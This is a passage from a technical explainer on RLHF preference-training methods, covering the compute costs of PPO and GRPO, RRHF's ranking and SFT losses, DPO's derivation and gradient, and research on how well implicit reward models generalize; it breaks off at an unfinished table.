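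PPO-based RLHF usually uses at most four separate networks, and developers can reduce that number. Yan's team added a small output layer to the policy to predict value and, for mathematics, replaced the reward model with a set of rules.

Fast generation can require extra copies of the policy. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 32 GPUs. Each of PPO's four models had four GPUs, and the remaining 16 held copies of the policy used only to generate text. These copies had to receive the new weights after every update, but the transfer took only 112 of the 4,489 seconds needed to process 1,024 prompts.

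### Time spent generating

Because the policy generates one token at a time, a 500-token response takes 500 passes through the network. Scoring or training on a finished response is faster because the network can process all 500 tokens at once. During generation, the GPU spends much of its time reading weights and stored results from memory, and Yan's team measured utilization below 40% on three types of GPU.

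Unequal response lengths waste more time, because a training step normally has to wait for the longest response in the batch. GPUs that finish their short responses early sit idle. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of one million chatbot conversations. The median response was 378 tokens long, but 5% were longer than 1,373 tokens.

Several teams have measured how much training time generation takes. Hu's team timed PPO on Llama 2 models with fast generation software. The *RLHFSpec* paper covers RLHF with the usual four models. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports on reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding, where models write long chains of reasoning. Gholipour's team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using response lengths from the logs of a commercial AI service.

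| Source | Training | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | PPO, 7 billion parameters | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO, 70 billion parameters | 50% |
| *RLHFSpec* | RLHF with four models | More than 68% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | GRPO, ordinary response lengths | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | GRPO, lengthened responses | 58% |
| *History Rhymes* | Coding, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
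| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | More than 95% |

The studies used different hardware, software and models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But response length has a clear effect, both across studies and within the two that varied it. For responses of ordinary chat length, generation takes about half to two-thirds of the time.

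Faster generation shortens only part of training, because scoring the responses and updating the model also take time. The RLHFSpec system uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the policy checks in a single pass. On chat prompts, this drafting and better scheduling made generation 2.1 times faster on average, and training as a whole 1.47 times faster.

### Dropping the value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value model but still samples from the policy. It generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response with the rest of its group:

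advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group of four responses consists of A, B, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so A's advantage is 1.41, C's is −1.41, and both copies of B get 0. The group average replaces the value model's prediction, and every token in a response gets the same advantage.

GRPO saves memory but needs several responses to every prompt. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, even though generating them took as long as usual. In the three-response example, four responses sampled from the reference model have a 7% chance of all being the same. The chance rises to 29% under the trained policy, which writes A 73% of the time.

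## How RRHF learns from responses collected before training

In RRHF, all text generation happens before training starts. The training program loads stored responses and adjusts the probabilities the policy gives them, much as in SFT. Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF adds only about 30 lines of Python to an SFT script.

### Collecting and ranking the responses

RRHF starts with several responses to each prompt, which can come from any source. Yuan's team mainly used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has two responses to each prompt and a human label for the better one. They had the starting model write four more. This model was either Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA or Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

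A scorer then ranks the responses. Yuan's team used a public reward model trained on the same dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who reused this data in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, explain that the reward model ranked all six responses, which form 15 pairs. Its ranking therefore replaced the human label on the original two wherever they disagreed.

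Generating the extra responses took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, about as long as the training. RRHF therefore still has to generate responses, but only once. Training then went through the stored responses three times, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few steps.

### The two losses

RRHF gives each response a score, which is its log-probability under the policy divided by its length in tokens:

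p(y) = log π(y | x) / |y|

The ranking loss compares these scores for every pair of responses to a prompt:

L_rank = Σ max( 0, p(y_worse) − p(y_better) )

The scorer's ratings determine which response in each pair is better. A pair adds to the loss only if the policy gives the worse response a higher score, and the penalty equals the gap between the policy's two scores.

The SFT loss covers only the response that the scorer ranked highest:

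L_SFT = −log π(y_best | x)

Yuan and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight. Multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results in their early tests.

When a pair is in the wrong order, the loss gradient with respect to the two scores is the same size whether the gap between them is large or small, and it becomes zero once the order is right. Yuan's team adapted the loss from an earlier summarization method, which also required a minimum gap between the scores. They dropped that requirement because RRHF worked well without it and the minimum gap would have been another setting to tune.

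The ranking score averages log-probabilities over tokens, but the published SFT loss sums them. For a 100-token response, each wrongly ordered pair therefore gives a token's log-probability a weight of 0.01, while the SFT loss gives it a weight of 1. Code that averages the SFT loss over tokens would make the ranking loss much more influential, so a ranking weight that works in one implementation may not suit another.

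Dividing a response's log-probability by its length helps keep the ranking loss from pushing the policy toward long, low-quality responses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested this correction in *SimPO*, a later method that also scores responses by their average log-probability. Removing it lowered one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive text. They explain that when the better response is longer, its total log-probability usually starts lower, so training has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response higher.

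### Working the three-response example

In the three-response example, the scorer ranks A first, B second and C third. The reference model is the starting policy, and its log-probabilities are −1.61, −0.69 and −1.20. Dividing by lengths of 4, 2 and 4 tokens gives scores of about −0.40 for A, −0.35 for B and −0.30 for C. This is the reverse of the correct order, so all three pairs incur a penalty:

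| Pair, better response first | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.40 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| A and C | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| B and C | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.05 |

The penalties add up to about 0.20 before rounding. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of A, which is 1.61, so the total loss is 1.81.

In the first training step, the gradient of the ranking loss pushes A's score up twice, because A is the better response in two pairs. It pushes C's score down twice, because C is the worse response in two pairs. B is better in one pair and worse in another, so its two pushes cancel. The SFT loss adds another upward push for A.

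The next table shows the losses for the reference model and for two policies from earlier sections. The milder policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective at a beta of 0.5 gives them 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02.

| Policy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking loss | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
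| Milder policy | −0.13 | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Best policy at beta = 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.70 | −0.98 | 0 | 0.31 |

Under the milder policy, A has the highest score, so both of its pairs have a penalty of zero and no longer affect training. The remaining penalty comes from the pair B and C. The policy generates B three times as often as C, but B has only two tokens, so its average log-probability per token is still slightly lower. Responses can therefore be in the correct order by probability but not by score.

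Under the last policy, every pair is in order, so the ranking loss is zero. The SFT loss is still positive, and further training lowers it until the policy always answers A. At a beta of 0.5, that policy scores lower on the KL-penalized objective than the milder one, but RRHF has no beta to control this trade-off.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 theory paper, describes a similar endpoint for reward maximization. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, which the paper calls "preference collapse". RRHF does not maximize expected reward, but its loss also favors putting all the probability on the best collected response. Training for three passes over a large dataset will normally stop well short of that.

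### Why training needs fewer models

RRHF's loss is an average over stored responses, whereas PPO's objective uses responses sampled from the policy. A language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a stored response in one pass, even if another model or a person wrote it. Because the text is fixed, ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights without having to go through a sampling step.

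RRHF also does not need a value model, because it compares each response with the others collected for the same prompt. GRPO makes a similar comparison between newly sampled responses.

Yuan and colleagues also cite the fixed responses as their reason for dropping the KL term. The scorer rates only the stored responses, so training cannot reward the policy for producing new kinds of text that the scorer overrates. This argument applies only if the responses stay fixed. When Yuan's team instead sampled from the policy as it changed, it began producing friendly but meaningless replies, and they added a KL penalty to limit this.

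However, training on fixed responses does not keep the policy close to its starting point. A KL penalty measures change across everything the policy might write. RRHF's losses depend only on the collected responses, so training can change the probability of other text without directly affecting the loss.

If the responses are scored before training, RRHF keeps only the policy in memory. It also needs the reward model only if it scores new responses during training. But Yuan's team acknowledges that RRHF uses more memory per prompt because it processes all of a prompt's responses together. Each of their 80 GB GPUs handled one prompt at a time, even though the team cut the prompts and responses to 192 tokens.

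### The role of the scorer

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) divides preference-training methods into "reward-based" ones, which train a reward model and then use it for reinforcement learning, and "reward-free" ones such as DPO. RRHF fits neither group well because it uses no reinforcement learning, but its main experiments used a trained reward model to rank the responses. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

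RRHF can also use scorers other than a reward model. Yuan's team used ChatGPT as the scorer to train a model called Wombat. They collected five responses to each of the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca's training data: two from ChatGPT and one each from LLaMA, Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the team ranked the responses by the sum of the four ratings. About 46,000 prompts produced usable scores. Training Wombat from Alpaca took four hours on eight GPUs.

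On a test of 80 questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It lost to ChatGPT, 548 to 669, but beat a version of Alpaca trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers, 612 to 574. This last result suggests that ranked responses from several models taught Wombat something that imitating ChatGPT alone did not. ChatGPT graded the training responses, including its own, so any bias toward its own style would have passed into the training data.

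RRHF can use human labels to rank responses, without a scoring model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with RRHF on the human-labeled summary pairs that Stiennon's team had collected. A separate reward model's average score for the summaries rose from −0.75 to −0.62 when the policy always chose the most likely next token, and from −0.08 to 0.85 with a form of beam search, which keeps several possible continuations open. With two responses per prompt, the ranking loss applies to one pair, and the SFT loss trains the policy to imitate the preferred response.

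RRHF uses rewards only to rank the responses, so doubling every reward changes nothing, whereas in PPO it acts like halving beta. But RRHF also ignores how much better one response is than another, so the loss penalizes a wrong order between two almost equally good responses as heavily as one between a good response and a terrible one.

To restore that information, Wang, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each pair's penalty by the difference between the two rewards, or by the square root of that difference. On the Helpful and Harmless data, the square-root version raised the average score from −0.72 to −0.66, and the full difference raised it to −0.69. These gains are modest, and the same reward model that ranked the training responses produced the scores.

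A second reward model, which had played no part in RRHF's training, gave a less favorable result. The scores below are for responses written with beam search. The two reward models use different scales, so only the changes within each column are meaningful:

| Model | Score from the reward model that ranked the responses | Score from the other reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before RRHF | −1.11 | 0.20 |
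| After RRHF | −0.83 | 0.02 |
| After RRHF with square-root weights | −0.77 | 0.11 |
| After RRHF with full-difference weights | −0.78 | 0.15 |

RRHF raised the policy's score from the reward model used in training but lowered its score from the other reward model. This looks like reward over-optimization, although the second reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. The drop occurred even though the policy never generated text during training, so using fixed responses does not fully protect RRHF from a flawed scorer. If the scorer overrates one kind of response, RRHF ranks it too high and may train the policy to imitate it.

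### How much the ranking loss contributes

Without the ranking loss, RRHF becomes SFT on the best collected response. Yuan and colleagues tested this version on Alpaca, using the average reward-model score:

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | −1.18 |
| SFT loss only | −1.14 |
| SFT and ranking losses | −1.03 |

The ranking loss accounts for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.15. Three repeated runs of a similar set-up scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so the difference is probably larger than ordinary variation between runs.

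A newer test found a much smaller benefit. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) varied the weight of the ranking loss on difficult chain-sum arithmetic problems, with a judge choosing the best solution for the SFT loss. A weight of 0.01 raised first-attempt accuracy by 1.1%, and a weight of 0.1 raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 1.5%. Weights of 0.5 or more reduced performance. The paper attributes most of RRHF's benefit in this setting to selecting and imitating the best solution, but leaves open whether a better scorer would make the ranking loss more useful.

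The results may differ because the tests measured different things. Yuan's team scored responses with the same reward model that had supplied the rankings, which gives an advantage to a loss that teaches those rankings. The arithmetic test measured correct answers. A wrong solution can also contain many correct steps, and lowering the probability of the whole solution makes those steps less likely too.

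The ranking loss does teach the policy to judge responses. Yuan and colleagues used each model's length-normalized log-probability to pick the better response in held-out human-labeled pairs, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.09% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| Reward model that ranked RRHF's training responses | 68.49% |

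RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy by almost 17 points. PPO also trains against a reward model, but it barely changed Alpaca's accuracy because it doesn't directly train the policy's average log-probabilities to match the ranking of responses. The RRHF policy remained less accurate than its scorer, as expected, since it learned from the scorer's rankings.

### Training without a reference model

A policy can learn to rank responses well and still generate poor responses. The ranking loss can fall because training makes the better response more likely or because it makes the worse one less likely, and the loss does not control where the probability taken from the worse response goes.

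Suppose the example prompt has a fourth possible response, D, which the reference model almost never writes and nobody has scored. A policy could give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The scores of A, B and C would then be −0.40, −0.46 and −0.58, which is the correct order. The ranking loss would be zero, although A would be no more likely than before and 30% of the responses would be D. A KL penalty would be large for this policy. In RRHF, only the SFT loss discourages it, because that loss stays at 1.61 until A becomes more likely.

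Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a serious case of this problem in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. They took 1,000 problems from GSM8K, generated eight solutions to each, and had ChatGPT rate the solutions. They then added RRHF's ranking loss to ordinary SFT on reference solutions. They also tried a modified ranking loss that raises the probability of better solutions but never directly lowers that of worse ones. The results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model were:

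| Training | Problems solved | Accuracy at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| SFT with RRHF's ranking loss | 7.5% | 87.4% |
| SFT with the modified ranking loss | 25.5% | 79.9% |

RRHF's ranking loss made the model much better at recognizing correct solutions but much worse at writing them. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the way the loss lowers the probability of lower-ranked solutions, many of which were still reasonable text. Reducing the weight of the ranking loss to 0.1 limited the damage, but the model still solved only 18.8% of the problems.

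The modified loss fixed the problem without a reference model, so the lack of one cannot fully explain the problem. Adding good sampled solutions to the SFT data did almost as well, at 25.1%. The experiment also differed from standard RRHF by applying the SFT loss to a supplied reference solution instead of the highest-ranked response.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) report another failure in *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*. They took a model that finds images matching a text query and trained it to prefer more attractive ones. With a loss based on RRHF, the results peaked after about 100 of 650 training steps. The model's ability to find matching images then fell rapidly to a level they considered unacceptable. They attribute this to the lack of a regularization term. A DPO-based loss with a reference model gave better results.

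This is weak evidence against RRHF itself, because the team's published loss formula leaves out two of RRHF's safeguards. It has no cut-off at zero, so training keeps widening the gap between two images' scores even after their order is right. It also has no SFT loss on the best response, although the team did keep training the model on its original image-matching task. The DPO-based loss differed in more than its reference model, since its effect on a pair shrinks as the gap grows. The model also chose images from a database instead of writing text.

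RRHF has avoided this kind of collapse in language-model tests that used both the cut-off and the SFT loss. Meng and colleagues tuned RRHF on four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and it raised each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.2 to 8.2 points, with the largest gain from 17.1% to 25.3%.

The SimPO paper also measures how far its method moves a policy from its starting point. SimPO has no reference model or KL penalty either, yet the divergence stayed fairly small. The paper attributes this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large language models to retain what they already know. Well-tuned runs did not collapse, but the paper warns that a policy trained this way could in principle reach a low loss while its writing deteriorates.

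## How DPO turns preference pairs into a loss without a separate reward model

DPO trains on stored responses, as RRHF does, but it shares the KL-penalized objective of PPO-based RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used an exact formula for the best policy under that objective. The formula relates the policy's probabilities to the reward, so a developer can fit those probabilities directly to preference labels.

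### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward minus beta times the log-ratio to the reference model. Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes:

−β · E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The bottom of the fraction is the reference model's probability, scaled up for good responses and down for bad ones. These scaled numbers usually don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

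Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each number by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, π*:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With π* in place, the objective simplifies to:

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and beta, so training the policy can change only the KL term. That term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, which makes π* the optimal policy.

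In the three-response example at a beta of 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward / beta) | Product | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The products sum to 2.02, which is Z, so β log Z is 0.35, the highest score any policy can get on the objective. The milder policy scored 0.30, which is 0.05 lower, because its KL divergence from π* is 0.10 and the objective falls by β, here 0.5, times that divergence.

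The formula is older than DPO, but it is hard to use by itself because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

### From the formula to a loss

DPO uses the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second still contains Z, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a label from the difference between two rewards, so the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

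P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

This expression predicts human labels from two language models' probabilities. Nobody knows π* at the start, so DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

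This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. In PPO-based RLHF, the trained reward model produces scores, and PPO then uses them to train a policy. DPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for that reward, so fitting the reward also trains the policy.

Under the best policy in the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.65, −0.35 and −1.35. Each is 0.35 below the true reward because it omits β log Z, but the gaps from A to B and from B to C are still exactly 1.

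Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model. Every ratio is then 1 and every implicit reward is 0, so the predicted chance that A beats B is 50%, and a pair labeled A over B has a loss of 0.69. Once the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.73 and 0.25, their implicit rewards differ by 1, the predicted chance rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss on that one pair could fall further if the gap widened. As with a reward model, only disagreement among the labels stops the gap from growing. A developer can inspect or cap a reward model's scores before PPO uses them, but DPO computes the gap from the policy's own probabilities, so widening it without limit drives B's probability toward zero relative to A's.

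The same substitution works for full rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, a generalization of Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Under the true rewards, it gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 49%. Z cancels here too, and Rafailov and colleagues derive the corresponding loss. Lambert reports that developers use it far less than the pairwise loss.

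### What the derivation assumes

DPO assumes that preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, or Plackett–Luce for rankings. If people's choices depend on something other than the difference between two scores, DPO still fits the closest scores it can, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best one for what people want. Ordinary reward-model training relies on the same assumption.

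The reference model must give every response a probability above zero, and beta must be positive, or the formula divides by zero. The first condition holds formally because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability, but the probability of a good answer can still be so small that no realistic beta would make it common.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real policy is a network whose weights affect many responses at once, and it may be unable to represent π*. DPO and PPO are equivalent in their ideal solutions, but they can produce different policies when the network can't represent π*, because DPO minimizes its loss on the stored pairs while PPO maximizes reward on the policy's own responses.

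Writing the reward this way loses no generality, provided the reference probabilities and beta are positive. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions with the same gaps between responses to each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and rewards of 101, 100 and 99 both become 0.65, −0.35 and −1.35. DPO therefore sets the arbitrary zero point that reward-model developers otherwise have to choose.

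### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to a pair. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. It starts at 0.5. The weight is 0.73 if the implicit reward puts the rejected response ahead by 1, and 0.27 if it puts the preferred response ahead by 1. When the preferred response leads by 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair barely affects the policy.

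The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, training would keep pushing every pair apart with the same force, regardless of the reference model. Rafailov's team tried that version, known as unlikelihood training, on Reddit summaries. The model produced meaningless text, including one summary that was mostly the word "when" repeated.

If each response in the example has one adjustable number, as in the policy-gradient calculation, a step on the pair A over B raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. When A's number has risen by 1 and B's has fallen by 1, the gap in implicit reward reaches 1, and the probabilities are 0.53 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.29 for C. A is then 2.96 times as likely as B, the same ratio as under the best policy, but C is almost as likely as before because no pair has included it. Pairs that compare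 C with A or B would lower its probability to 0.02.

The loss on a pair therefore depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not on their overall level. A policy that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80 would have the same loss of 0.31 on the pair A over B, even though it writes A less often than the reference model does and usually writes the worst response, C. Training wouldn't produce this policy if it could adjust each probability separately, but a network uses the same weights for all responses, so an update to one can change the others. According to Lambert, a core problem of DPO is that training often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and may shift the lost probability to text outside the training data.

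### How the loss differs from RRHF's

RRHF and DPO both compare log-probabilities of stored responses, but they differ in almost every detail. RRHF's ranking loss is a hinge loss, which is zero when a pair is in the right order and otherwise grows linearly with the gap in log-probability.

| | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | Log-probability divided by length | Beta times the change in log-probability from the reference model |
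| Push on a pair in the right order | None | Shrinks as the gap grows |
| Push on a pair in the wrong order | Constant | Grows with the error, up to a limit |
| Effect of mixed labels | The scorer supplies one order | The gap settles where it matches the share of votes |
| Extra term | Imitation of the best response | None |

In DPO, the preferred response only has to gain more relative to the reference model than the other response does, whereas RRHF requires it to have the higher score under the policy itself. With a beta of 2, for example, the DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy gives A a probability of 0.33 and B a probability of 0.49, even though people prefer A. This happens because the large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, which gives B a much higher probability than A.

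The reference model also partly replaces RRHF's length normalization. DPO measures each response's log-probability relative to its log-probability under the reference model, so this log-ratio starts at zero for responses of any length. But DPO sums changes over tokens instead of averaging them. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 400-token response rises by 4 and that of a 100-token response by 1. Small changes spread across a long response can therefore produce a large gap, which RRHF prevents by dividing by length.

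### What DPO needs during training, and what it needs before

A DPO training step takes a batch of stored pairs and calculates the log-probabilities of each pair's preferred and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model, giving four values per pair. The loss takes about four lines of code. As in RRHF, the loss depends only on stored text, so the policy never has to generate responses.

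DPO doesn't need a value model either. Rafailov and colleagues show that β log Z(x), the term that cancels, acts as a baseline for how much reward a prompt offers regardless of the response. DPO never has to estimate this baseline because it always compares two responses to the same prompt.

Even the reference model doesn't have to be loaded during training. Its weights are fixed, so its log-probabilities for the stored responses are fixed too. A developer can calculate them once, save them and unload the model before training starts. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use compared with running both models together.

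DPO relies on preference pairs prepared before training. In the first experiments, Rafailov's team built the movie-review pairs by having a GPT-2 model write four continuations of each of 25,000 openings and a sentiment classifier rank them, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. For summaries, the team reused human labels on text from a different but similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, it used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, whose responses came from an undisclosed language model.

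DPO removes the reward model from fine-tuning, but something still has to judge the responses to label the data. A scoring model labeled the movie-review pairs, much as one usually produces RRHF's rankings. The label can even be a guess based on which model wrote each response. For SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, Lambert reports that the preferred responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion.

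The dialogue data raised another difficulty because the model that wrote the responses was not available to serve as the reference. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the preferred responses and used the result as both the reference model and the starting policy. This makes the reference model more likely to produce text like that in the pairs, but it is still a substitute for the model that wrote them.

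### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

Developers can measure the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out preference pairs, as they do for a separate reward model. This also tests the policy, because the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. An error in the implicit reward for a response means the policy has made that response too likely or too unlikely relative to the alternatives.

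Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model on the same pairs. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three preference datasets, and tested each result on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. Averaged over the nine combinations, the accuracies were:

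| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| From other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

DPO's implicit reward model and the separate one were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The result held when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, by training on Reddit summaries and testing on news, and when they changed only the responses, by having Llama 3 models write new ones.

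However, the implicit reward did better in some tests with one 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. It beat the separate reward model by about a point on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the separate reward model, with most of its advantage on reasoning and easy chat questions. When the same model was trained on either of the other two datasets, the separate reward model did better by 6 to 7 points.

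Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat or on mathematics, then changed the test responses in different ways:

| Training data | Test responses | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
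| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the content stayed similar. It did as well as the separate reward model or better when the subject changed completely, so it is not less accurate on all unfamiliar text. On familiar chat data, Lin's team found no consistent gap between the two, while Razin's team found one of more than 10 points. The teams used different models and training runs, which evidently affect the size of the gap.

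In a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, because training had taught it to prefer paraphrased disagreement.

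A separate reward model scores a response by applying one set of weights to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two responses that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one raises the other. DPO's implicit reward is instead a sum over the specific tokens in the response, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must add up to one. Making "yes" more likely as the opening word therefore leaves less probability for "certainly", although the two mean the same.

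With adjustable numbers like those in the three-response example, a step on the pair A over B leaves the numbers of any other two responses unchanged, so their implicit rewards stay tied no matter how long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token responses, when the network's internal representations are frozen, the implicit reward's accuracy on responses absent from training stays at exactly 50%, whereas a separate reward model can do much better. Real training also changes the representations, which weakens the result, but the experiments with fully trained models also favor a separate reward model.

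Other researchers had suggested a different reason, that the implicit reward must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, which is harder. Razin's team tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, yet its policy produced no correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a correct route can become ten times as likely and still be extremely rare.

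That result also limits what we can conclude from these accuracies about DPO as a training method. A policy can rank responses almost perfectly and still be unable to write a good one, so a difference of a few points in ranking accuracy does not translate directly into better or worse answers.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the judgments on text the models had generated. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data, relabeled by a larger reward model in place of people. For each test prompt, they sampled between 2 and 16 responses and had each kind of reward model pick the best and the worst. The separate reward model was more accurate at every number of responses tested. It had the same size and starting point as the policy, so the finding may not carry over to a small reward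 model paired with a large policy.

The paper attributes the difference partly to flexibility. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the layer that outputs a single score has about 2,000 weights, while the layer that outputs token probabilities has about 103 million. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorized them almost perfectly within three passes, and its loss on correctly labeled pairs rose. The separate reward model's loss stayed near chance level. Because the experiment covered only three passes at one learning rate, it doesn't rule out memorization by reward models, and InstructGPT's first reward model did overfit.

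Developers can label new responses with a separate reward model or with DPO's implicit reward, and the choice affects the policy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with iterative DPO, the final win rate was 72.7% with labels from a separate reward model and 66.8% with labels from the implicit reward. Lin's team found the same pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

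Zhang's team used these findings to build a method called DP3O, which adds a separate reward model to DPO but still trains only on stored responses. The reward model first estimates the probability that people prefer the labeled winner in each stored pair. The policy then trains toward that probability or a mixture of it and the original label. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and the policy trains on that estimate alone, the gap in implicit reward settles at 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap if the dataset contained only one label for the pair.

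The gains over DPO were real but moderate. The win rates below average two comparisons, one with the SFT model's responses and one with the preferred responses in the dataset, as judged by the larger reward model:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
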